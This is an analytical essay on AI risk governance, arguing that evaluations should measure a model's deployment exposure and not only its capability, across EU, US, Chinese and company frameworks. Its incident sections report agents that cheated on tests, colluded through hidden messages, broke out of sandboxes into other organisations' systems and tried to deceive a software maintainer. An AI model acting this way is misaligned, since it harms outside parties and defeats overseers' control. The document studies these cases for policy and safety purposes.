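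| Reach | Numbers of business users and end-users; scalability; how the developer releases and distributes the model |
| Coupling | Interactions with other AI models and systems |
| Vulnerability | Vulnerability of the social, ecological or other environment that the model may affect |
| Attackers | Number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model, and whether attack or defence has the advantage |
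| Other | How easily someone could remove the safeguards or steal the model; weak infrastructure security; lack of transparency; use for unsuitable tasks |

Coupling gets the least attention. A model that can operate a power station is clearly on the list. A power company whose staff can no longer plan repairs without a chatbot is harder to place, because the chatbot has no access to the station and doesn't interact with other AI systems. (The list is open-ended, and another appendix names the potential for chain reactions as one characteristic of systemic risks.)

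### From the list to the decision

A company that signs the Code has to consider these sources when it identifies a model's risks. Four risks count as systemic whatever the company finds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The company must then test the model in conditions that match its expected use, including similar software and tools. For example, if the company plans to sell the model to payments companies that will let the model create transfers, testers should give the model comparable tools. The same applies if similar models already do this work and the company can't rule out that its own will too.

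After release, the company must keep gathering information, for instance through user feedback, incident forms and privacy-preserving logs. If changes such as new tools or new uses seriously weaken its case that the risks are acceptable, it must update its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must normally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

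The Code does not include a way to score exposure. The company must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but the Code gives a single word, such as "moderate", as an example of an acceptable estimate. It doesn't say how much ten million extra users, or access to a power grid, should raise that estimate. Two companies could record identical facts about their deployments, and one could write "moderate" while the other writes "critical". The Code also requires scrutiny in proportion to the risk, and the AI Office held workshops on proportionate evaluation in March 2026.

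For each systemic risk, the company sets tiers that help it decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must define these tiers by what the model can do, and it "may additionally" use propensities, risk estimates or other measures. The final decision must take into account everything the company has learned, including about exposure.

The Code's rules for "similarly safe or safer" models show the same preference. They let a company skip some steps, including independent outside testing. Suppose a company has assessed a chatbot with 100,000 users and now wants to build an equally capable model into a phone's operating system, where it can read messages and make payments for millions of people. The new model qualifies if it scores no higher on capability benchmarks and has no known differences in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. Its new tools and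 users affect whether it qualifies only if the company foresees a materially different way for the model to cause harm, or has other reasonable grounds to think the risk has risen. A careful company would probably see such grounds here, but the Code does not require it to compare users or tools.

### User numbers in the AI Act

Reach has a more definite role earlier, when the Commission decides which models the systemic-risk rules cover. The AI Act presumes that a model is covered if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

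Several of these criteria describe the model and its training, such as the number of parameters, the data and the computing power. Others concern exposure, including the tools the model can access, the number of registered end-users, and whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. The Act presumes such an impact once a developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.

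This threshold is easy to check but crude, because it counts a freelance translator and a national bank each as one business user. A model that 10,000 small shops use for product descriptions would meet it, but one that 9,000 hospitals use would not. Meeting it satisfies only one of the criteria, and the Commission would still have to weigh the rest. Once the rules cover a model, the developer goes back to tiers based on capability.

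The compute threshold may soon cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years. They suggested raising it or adding thresholds based on other factors, particularly capability, but did not propose giving user numbers a bigger role.

### The companies' own frameworks

Signatories of the Code must also have a safety framework, though the main developers wrote theirs before the Code existed. These frameworks change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) is now at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the third new version in ten weeks. Google DeepMind's framework has been at version 3.1 since April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* was at version 2 when METR compared the policies in December 2025, and OpenAI has been rewriting it since.

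| | What the thresholds measure | Where deployment enters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mostly capability; for one risk, also access and reliance | In that threshold, and in the choice of safeguards |
| OpenAI | Capability ("High" and "Critical") | In the safeguards that a model at each level needs |
| Google DeepMind | Capability ("Tracked" and "Critical" levels) | In reviews before launches and some large internal deployments |

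A model with the necessary abilities can cross Anthropic's threshold for access and reliance, described earlier, because staff give it more access, even if nobody retrains it. OpenAI's High and Critical levels include no equivalent threshold, and Astra's access to networks and tools did not affect its grade.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines a Critical Capability Level as one at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures to reduce it. The definition deliberately leaves out most details of the deployment. Staff likewise assess the inherent risk first, then choose safeguards, assess the residual risk, and decide whether to accept it. The framework lists the scope of a deployment and past incidents among the factors to consider, so exposure can affect the decision once a model has reached a threshold.

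Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explain that when a model reaches a Critical level, the company conducts a safety case review before launching it externally. This is a detailed analysis meant to show that the risks have been reduced to a manageable level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the company now also reviews large-scale internal deployments. Flynn and colleagues give two reasons: such a model might take harmful actions that nobody directed, and developers will probably use it to build and deploy other AI systems. Under this framework, the scale of a deployment and what depends on it affect whether a review takes place, but only after the model has scored high on a capability test.

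Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework to catch less extreme risks sooner. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, they trigger assessment and safeguards when a risk becomes significant but before the model reaches a Critical level. The new levels set a lower threshold on the same capability scale and don't add a scale for exposure, so a model of modest ability with a billion users could stay below both levels.

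Google DeepMind's latest published assessment, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), has the same division. It puts monitoring after launch and a trusted-access programme under mitigations, and compares the model with the Critical and Tracked levels in a separate part on frontier safety. This arrangement is sensible, since access controls are safeguards, but it makes growth in exposure easy to overlook when the tests have found no dangerous ability.

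### China: a framework for models and a standard for applications

Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, and Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, wrote a framework that considers the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability together. They call this E-T-C analysis. For example, a model that can write malicious code poses a different risk on a public website that criminals can use than on a closed network with ten vetted engineers.

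The analysis helps developers set red lines, which are outcomes nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which are specific threat scenarios that could lead to those outcomes. A model that has crossed neither line is in the green zone and is suitable for routine deployment with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

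*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied this to 18 models, none of which crossed a red line. In tests of persuasion and manipulation, most were in the yellow zone. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, though AI systems have become much more capable since.

The experiments covered the three parts of the analysis very unevenly. Most measured enabling capability, for instance by having models break into test servers or find errors in laboratory protocols. Some examined the model itself as a threat source by testing its propensity to lie under pressure or deliberately underperform. None measured how many human attackers there are or how skilled they are. The deployment environment appeared only as the setting of a test, and no experiment counted a model's users or the systems connected to it. Each model received one zone per experiment, regardless of where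 it was deployed.

The gaps are clearest in the risks that depend most on deployment. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* has four domains: misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Accidents include errors in safety-critical infrastructure, where a single failure can set off a catastrophic chain of others. This domain is the closest to coupling, and the only one the 2025 experiments left out. The experiment on systemic risk, in which several AI agents worked together to commit fraud, received no zone because, according to a footnote, this risk can't be assessed from the relationship between model capability and risk alone.

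A later edition came a little closer to measuring an environment. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed agents running on the software OpenClaw and interacting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They report that this may not have made the agents less safe. The result concerns how a live setting affects an agent's propensities, not how many people or systems the agents could harm. They also mention that open models accounted for about a third of usage on one large platform in late 2025, but they use this as a reason to test more open models, not to estimate the risk of any of them.

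China's official standards start from the application. The government committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. As SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes it, assessors place a risk at one of five levels according to where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. That puts exposure next to capability in the grade itself. (Version 3.0 was out by September 2026, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.)

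In July 2026, TC260 released a draft standard with a more detailed method. According to China Briefing (2026), developers and operators would classify an application by its sector, its task (such as supporting decisions or controlling a machine) and its capabilities. They would then grade it by the probability and severity of harm. Its overall level would be the highest grade it received for any risk.

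The draft is open for comment until September 2027. Standards of this type are usually recommendations, though regulators often use them to judge whether companies comply with binding laws. The approach would also take a lot of work, because China had more than 700 registered generative models by the end of 2025 and each may have many applications. A general-purpose assistant doesn't belong to a single sector or task, so if its operator classifies it as a writing tool and customers use it to check medical doses, the grade will be too low.

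### What two reviews found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 on 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the largest risk it is willing to accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. Such a tolerance would give companies a reason to measure exposure. For example, a company that promised to keep the chance of a billion-dollar loss below one in 10,000 a year would have to know how many customers had given the model access to large sums, since doubling that number could break the promise. A company that promised only to add safeguards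 once a model can carry out a certain attack would not need that number to keep its promise.

The scores reflect what companies wrote, which may be more or less than what they do, and depend more on whether a company made a commitment than on how good the commitment is. SaferAI based its grading on a risk management framework that its own staff had helped to develop. At least three of the companies have since revised their frameworks or begun to rewrite them.

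Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) address exposure more directly in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review led from Oxford. They found that many companies' frameworks concentrate on capabilities and propensities and pay less systematic attention to affordances and deployment context. In their view, this can hide how a model's settings, forms of access and connections to other software affect the risk. Two of the review's contributors also worked on the SaferAI grading, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

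The review's examples from older industries set limits per unit of exposure, which capability thresholds don't. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. At the aviation limit, a type of aircraft that flies 50 million hours a year would have one such failure about every 20 years, and a type that flies ten times as much would have one every two years. A model either reaches a capability threshold or doesn't, regardless of how many times it runs.

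Ziosi and colleagues also criticise companies for judging a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline such as a competitor's model. The baseline can move, so if ten models in a row each pose 5% more risk than the one before, every comparison looks acceptable even though the last model poses 63% more risk than the original baseline. Total risk also grows as people use more models, even if no model is riskier than its predecessor.

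The reviewers class the neglect of affordances and deployment as a problem of implementation, which suggests they see broad agreement that companies should examine both. But the data are often missing. Companies publish few of their usage statistics, and figures on where customers have built models into their products come mostly from voluntary reports, surveys and public registers. A developer may know how many requests a customer's software sends without knowing whether a hospital depends on the answers. Developers therefore couldn't close the whole gap by rewriting their frameworks.

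### State laws in the US

Two US states require such frameworks by law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and it must cover the risks of using models inside the company. Developers must also send summaries of their assessments of these internal-use risks to the state's emergency office, normally every three months.

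New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for reporting and uses the same revenue threshold for its strictest duties.

Revenue is a rough sign of reach, but it measures the whole company rather than any one model. A start-up with little income could have given away an agent that millions of people use. The law also requires companies to follow their published frameworks, which makes it only as demanding as those frameworks. A company that never promised to track what its model can reach would not violate its framework by failing to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that California can fine a company up to $1 million for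 violating its own framework, though what would count as a violation is legally unclear. Most companies use phrases such as "as appropriate" for important steps.

### Testing inside a company

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems, and it is now in dispute whether the EU's rules cover models still in testing. The Commission has asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as early as that month.

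Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to such tests because it exempts research. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A test arguably became a real-world test when the agent reached another company's computers. The companies could answer that they had planned a laboratory test, and that an accident doesn't change what kind of test it was.

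The Code gives the Commission some support. Signatories agree to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. They also agree to isolate models so that they can't copy themselves to outside systems, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. However, the Code is a voluntary way of meeting the Act's requirements, so it probably can't create legal duties where the Act doesn't apply. The full risk assessment and the report to the AI Office also aren't due until a model goes on the market, so a company could use the model internally for months before then.

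Such a model might have only a few hundred users, all of them employees, so a regulator would learn little about its danger from user numbers. A list of the company systems the model can change and the routes by which it could reach the internet would be more useful.

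## The case for measuring exposure, premise by premise

Listing every system a model can change takes time, and developers already spend a lot of time on capability tests. The argument that someone should measure exposure as well has five premises:

1. Evaluations exist to inform decisions about harm.
2. If a model's propensities stay the same, the harm it does varies with its exposure.
3. Evaluators can estimate exposure early enough to affect the decision.
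4. The deployer sets a system's exposure, and the model doesn't.
5. Reporting exposure will lead to better decisions.

The argument depends on all five premises. For example, if nobody can estimate a model's exposure until a year after its release, the estimate can't help a developer decide whether to release it.

### Premise 1: Evaluations exist to inform decisions about harm

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about AI safety can't be answered without knowing the context. Their main example is a phishing email, which may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The harm comes from the linked page, which the model has no access to. To stop a model from writing such emails, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences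 against misuse to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

The same point applies to disinformation. Research on social media found that true but misleading information contributed about 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false information did. A model that wrote only true sentences could still supply material for disinformation.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also make exceptions for outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as sexual images of children. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, holds that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The two sides are closer than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider red-teaming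 or safety training useless. Their dispute is mostly about where to put the defences. A developer who put all of them in the model would still need to know how much harm would follow if they failed.

Someone could accept all this and still object that testers should measure models and leave risk to risk managers, just as a laboratory can test steel cable without knowing which bridge it will hold up. This division of labour keeps test results comparable across companies and keeps testers out of arguments about customers they know nothing about. Some participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured a different division, in which developers produce at least a basic risk model and outside evaluators check or extend it with independent information.

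The comparison with steel works only if someone downstream knows the load, and for AI often nobody does. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that companies know their models' abilities and how customers use them, while governments hold intelligence about attackers and about society's weak points. Ziosi and colleagues write that a risk model has to combine usage data, incident reports, capability tests and studies of how much AI helps people do harm.

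Testers also have to decide which attackers they are testing for. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) explains that AI can add to an attacker's resources, but that a novice starts with far fewer than a state laboratory. In one study it describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the 153 participants completed the multi-stage work. The first result would worry a government more if many people with laboratories could use the model, but neither study measured how many could.

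A tester can therefore leave the measurement of exposure to someone else. The premise requires only that someone measures it before the decision, and that the tester describes the test results in terms that person can use.

### Premise 2: With the same propensities, harm varies with exposure

This premise is hard to deny for ordinary failures, such as the payments assistant's wrong transfers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* predicts that, other things equal, limiting an AI system's affordances and permissions would make harm from a loss of control less likely, less severe and shorter-lived.

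The premise looks weaker for the gravest harms. If a model could guide a trained biologist through making a pandemic virus, a single user might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Once a service is so large that it almost certainly has such a user, doubling its size barely changes the risk. A regulator who cared only about pandemics might reasonably ignore user numbers and ask what the model can do.

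However, this objection concerns reach, which is only one part of exposure. A single run can cause a blackout only if it can affect a power grid. The *Playbook* also says that developers and governments should reject some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits and safeguards. That rule applies however capable the model is, so for this harm, one of the gravest, the decision depends on affordances and hardly at all on capability.

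The virus is different because the developer controls few of the remaining obstacles. To cause an epidemic, someone with the model's answer still needs a laboratory and materials and has to get past the screening of DNA orders, and taking away the model's tools changes none of this. The developer can still decide who may ask, but if it can't identify the one dangerous biologist among its users, it has to judge the risk by what the model can explain.

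Judging risk by capability also assumes that evaluators can measure capability, but no test can prove that a model lacks an ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from hacking tests. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a common type. Other researchers then put different software around the same model, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. A developer that had relied on the 5% figure would have benefited from a second safeguard, such as a limit on which systems the model could reach.

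That second defence also has a weakness, because if nobody knows the upper limit of a model's abilities, nobody can be sure the model will stay within the access it has.

### Premise 3: Evaluators can estimate exposure in time

Koessler and colleagues make the most careful case for relying on capability instead. They compare capability thresholds with two alternatives. A compute threshold is easy to check but only loosely related to harm, so they would use it to select models for closer examination. A risk threshold, which limits the probability of a given amount of harm, is the best guide in principle. But risk is hard to estimate because AI has caused few large incidents, researchers understand its failures poorly, and the relevant facts are split between companies and governments. Capability thresholds are easier to apply than risk thresholds and more closely related to harm than compute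 thresholds. Koessler and colleagues advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

Their advice doesn't remove the need to estimate exposure. Suppose a company will accept at most a 0.1% chance each year that somebody uses its model to cause a $1 billion loss. If 1,000 would-be attackers can use the model, each can have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of success. If the company admits only vetted customers and ten attackers slip through, that limit rises to one in 10,000, so the company can set a higher capability threshold. If it later opens the service to everyone and keeps the same threshold, the yearly chance of the loss could rise to almost 10%. The threshold is stated as a level of capability but depends on an estimate of exposure, which the company might forget to update.

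Koessler and colleagues make the related criticism that companies set their own thresholds mostly by asking whether an ability could cause great harm, not how likely the harm is. This can make thresholds too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may strengthen its defences.

Three obstacles remain. People find uses for a general-purpose model that its developer never considered. Businesses that build products on the model hold much of the data about what depends on it. And a developer can't recall published weights.

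Evaluators can handle some of the uncertainty with ranges. If a developer expects between 50 and 200 hospitals to use its model, it can plan for 200. If its honest estimate is anywhere from zero to 5,000, the range is of little use, and the developer can limit access instead of predicting it. A developer that must approve each hospital, and approves no more than 100, knows the maximum in advance. If it later wants to admit more, that is a natural time to test the model again.

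*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends this kind of repeated assessment because a deployment may gain tools or responsibilities after its first evaluation. CSIS likewise suggests that government agencies should require reassessment after material changes in a model's performance. Retesting a whole system after every change would be expensive, so it matters how much a company can learn from records it already has.

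Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, studied this for a coding agent. A second model scores the risk of each action the agent proposes, and at first every action goes ahead. Suppose the company now wants to end a run whenever a score exceeds 0.94. It can go through its old runs and find the first point at which the new rule would have acted differently:

- If the rule would never have acted, the old result stands.
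- If the rule would have ended the run, the company needs to know when any harm occurred, because harm before that point would have happened anyway.
- If the rule would have refused the action and let the agent try again, no record exists of what the agent would have done next. The company has to rerun the agent from that point or assume the worst.

In their experiments, omitting the timing of harm from the log multiplied the harm a company couldn't rule out by up to 2.5. A log of 7,200 runs was not enough to decide whether to adopt either of two rules that let the agent try again. The researchers then reran only the blocked runs from saved states and reached the same decisions as a live test, using half as many calls to the agent.

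The method works best when a company is making its rules stricter, because old logs help least with changes that increase exposure. A company that wants to raise its payment agent's limit from $5,000 to $50,000 has no logs of how the agent behaves with the higher limit. Zhao and colleagues say that assessing a looser rule requires new runs, similar logged cases or worst-case estimates. The method also assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't change its behavior when it learns of the new rule.

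### Premise 4: The deployer sets exposure, and the model doesn't

A company normally decides which systems its agents can reach. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents had gone beyond what their testers expected. All three were measuring how well models could attack computer systems and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to do so.

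| Tester | Access the tester assumed | Access the agents had | What the agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An isolated network with one internal service for installing software | The internet, after agents broke through the isolation | Hugging Face's live systems, accounts on other services and an OpenAI research cluster |
| Anthropic | No internet | The internet, because of a mistake in the setup | The live systems of three organisations |
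| AISI | The internet, which AISI allowed on purpose | The same | A public software project and real people |

OpenAI (2026) described its test environment as highly isolated when it first reported the incident on 21 July. The day before, the company had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

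OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fuller account. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage. Its agents were trying to cheat on a test by finding the answers. They were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages and pool their discoveries. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI had therefore misjudged the agents' access to the internet and also counted runs as separate when they had become a group.

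The incident also shows how much a model's behaviour depends on the setting. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure during such tasks. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI had left these out of its internal evaluations, where it relied on isolation to prevent harm.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported six runs in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. Claude had been instructed that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left a connection open. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The two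 organisations Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but four of the six came from the same scenario, so the rate is weak evidence about other tests. The three models involved also behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison.

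AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and writes that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

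The Anthropic and AISI incidents are consistent with the premise, because people set the access in both. Anthropic trusted a setting without checking it, and AISI underestimated what newer agents would do with access it knew they had. In OpenAI's case, the agents changed their own exposure. A correct list of everything OpenAI had allowed them to reach would have left out Hugging Face. For models this capable, the premise is false as it stands, because the deployer decides only what access a model starts with, and the model's abilities and behaviour help determine what it eventually reaches.

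This gives evaluators a reason to test their assumptions about exposure. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them before outside experts. Its list includes the assumptions that testers have considered every route to harm and have brought out a model's full abilities. An assumption about exposure, such as that the agents cannot reach the internet, would be a natural addition.

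Anthropic has adopted a similar practice. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it asks outside testers to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. They should also have the model itself look for ways out, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Such a check would probably have found the connection that Anthropic's partner left open.

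Measuring exposure might not have prevented the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. Asking a model to look for an escape also tests its capability, so a failed search doesn't prove that no escape exists. Evaluators of very capable models should therefore record what the agents could reach if the isolation failed, as well as what they can reach while it holds.

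They also need to watch the agents during the test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the monitoring may work less well on the next one.

### Premise 5: Reporting exposure will improve decisions

A low exposure score can make a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI's research model ran in a sandbox, so it would have scored low on Muhammad and colleagues' proposed exposure scale on the day its agents entered Hugging Face's systems. A minimum score for isolated models would reduce this error, but someone would still have to choose the minimum.

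Companies may also have reasons to keep the figure low. Koessler and colleagues worry that risk thresholds would tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates, because the uncertainty leaves plenty of room for judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar problem in testing for misuse. A developer that builds the best possible attack with its own model may have to admit that it is releasing a tool for attackers, so it has a reason not to find out. Measuring exposure could create the same problem, since a company that counts the hospitals relying on its model may learn that it needs costly safeguards.

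Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and having different people make different parts of an estimate. For exposure, one team could list the systems an agent can reach while another tries to prove the list incomplete. Much of the list would also be easier to audit than an estimate of risk, because an auditor can directly check whether an agent has write access to a database, but not whether its chance of causing a disaster is one in 10,000.

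Accurate information still has to reach someone who will act on it. In late May, more than six weeks before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw agents gain forbidden internet access. The team therefore had evidence that the assumed exposure was wrong. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Staff repaired the service and resumed the tests, but the leaders handling the outage didn't know about the agents' message exchange or understand its significance.

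Companies could reduce this problem by deciding in advance how they will respond to each change in exposure. For example, a company could commit to stopping a test if an agent connects to any system that isn't on the list. Koessler and colleagues make the same argument for risk thresholds, which they say can ensure that companies act on their estimates and prevent them from deciding afterwards that whatever risk they found was acceptable.

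A company could also treat high and low exposure differently. High exposure would always be a reason to add safeguards, but low exposure would justify removing them only after someone had tested the limits on access, and only until the access changed. This would make "low exposure" harder to use as an excuse. However, some models that are harmless in their actual setting would keep expensive protections because nobody had tested their isolation, which is a version of the excessive strictness that Koessler and colleagues criticise.

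This premise has the least direct support. Koessler and colleagues draw on aviation, nuclear power and other industries, where engineers have far better data than exist for AI, and their argument concerns estimates of overall risk. A decision-maker with an accurate list of an agent's permissions would plausibly do better than one without it, but it is unknown how often the list would change the decision.

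### A dangerous model in isolation

The premises are stronger for some models than for others. Suppose a model is good enough at hacking to do $10 billion of damage, and its developer keeps it in a sandbox. The developer can estimate how likely the sandbox is to fail instead of scoring the model's exposure as zero. If the developer estimates a one in 10,000 chance each year that the model gets out and does the damage, the expected harm is $1 million a year, but if the true chance is one in 100, the expected harm is $100 million a year.

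The developer will struggle to tell these apart. Thousands of clean runs in one sandbox provide little reassurance if the sandbox has a flaw that no agent has found yet. The capability test is more informative here, since it shows how much is at stake and whether the model might be able to find the flaw. Exposure still matters because the developer can change it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated its research model, encrypted it and removed researchers' access. A model can't break out while nobody is running it, although someone might still steal it.

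### A mild model that everyone uses

Narayanan and Kapoor mention an investigation that found high rates of wrong answers about elections in most of the models it tested. Suppose 50 million people ask a chatbot how to register to vote, and it gives 2% of them, or one million people, a deadline that is too late. If one in 20 of those people relies on the answer and misses the real deadline, 50,000 people lose their vote. If the mistake is about a single state's deadline, the lost votes could decide a close election there.

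A threshold for dangerous capabilities would miss this problem, because even a weak model can get a date wrong. Finding the 2% still requires testing the model, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that studying models makes sense for harms of this kind. But the 2% alone doesn't show whether the mistake affects 50 voters or 50,000.

All five premises hold fairly well in this case. The company can use its logs to count questions about voting, and a chatbot that gets dates wrong isn't going to extend its own access. The number of people who check the answer elsewhere, which is a matter of vulnerability, is the hardest to find. The company may not need that number, because once it knows that millions of people ask, it can send them to the official election website.

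### An open-weight release

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of the model's exposure. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that developers can't monitor such models through an API, and that these models tend to be the easiest to retrain. Users can therefore change the model's propensities too. Barnett and Thiergart add that attackers with the weights have nearly the same access to the model as evaluators, who normally have more.

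The third and fourth premises mostly fail here. The developer can't count the copies, and no single deployer controls what they can access. The developer can still assume the worst case, in which anyone who wants the model has it, with whatever tools they can supply. With exposure fixed at its maximum, the decision depends on capability and on how well society could cope.

Exposure matters most before a developer publishes a model's weights, because publishing them is a decision about exposure that the developer can't reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend assessing how much risk a release adds beyond existing models and other technology, separately for each kind of misuse. In 2024, they considered the added risk from open models low for the automated discovery of software flaws and substantial for sexual images made without consent. Their judgement about software flaws is now out of date.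 OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities behind the Hugging Face incident.

Wide access also helps defenders. Hugging Face used open models to contain the intrusion and reconstruct it, and CSIS reports that AI let the company work through more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Some measurement is still possible after an open model is released. Many people use open models through hosting companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor would require every host to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Those standards would not cover anyone who runs the model on their own computers, as a careful attacker would.

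### A model that only its developer uses

User count is a poor measure of exposure for a model that only its developer's staff use, because the model can still have extensive affordances. It may write the company's code, run experiments and work near the weights of other models. Barnett and Thiergart warned in 2024 that training and internal use alone could lead to a loss of control, in which case an evaluation just before release would come too late. AISI similarly concluded from the incidents of 2026 that harm can come from capable agents in internal research as well as from misuse of public models. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses as well as public releases.

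The developer is well placed to measure this kind of exposure because it owns the systems, accounts and logs. Anthropic's experience suggests that measuring exposure can change decisions. In April 2026, its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its staff were using so many autonomous agents. Anthropic then reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and customer data, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those that other companies ran for it. The earliest of its three incidents also dates from April 2026.

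OpenAI's new rules combine capability with exposure. If a model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company now requires monitoring of its written reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools. For models like Astra, the requirement also covers every other use with tools. Whether OpenAI has to monitor a run depends on the model's capability and whether the run involves tools, but not on how many people use the model.
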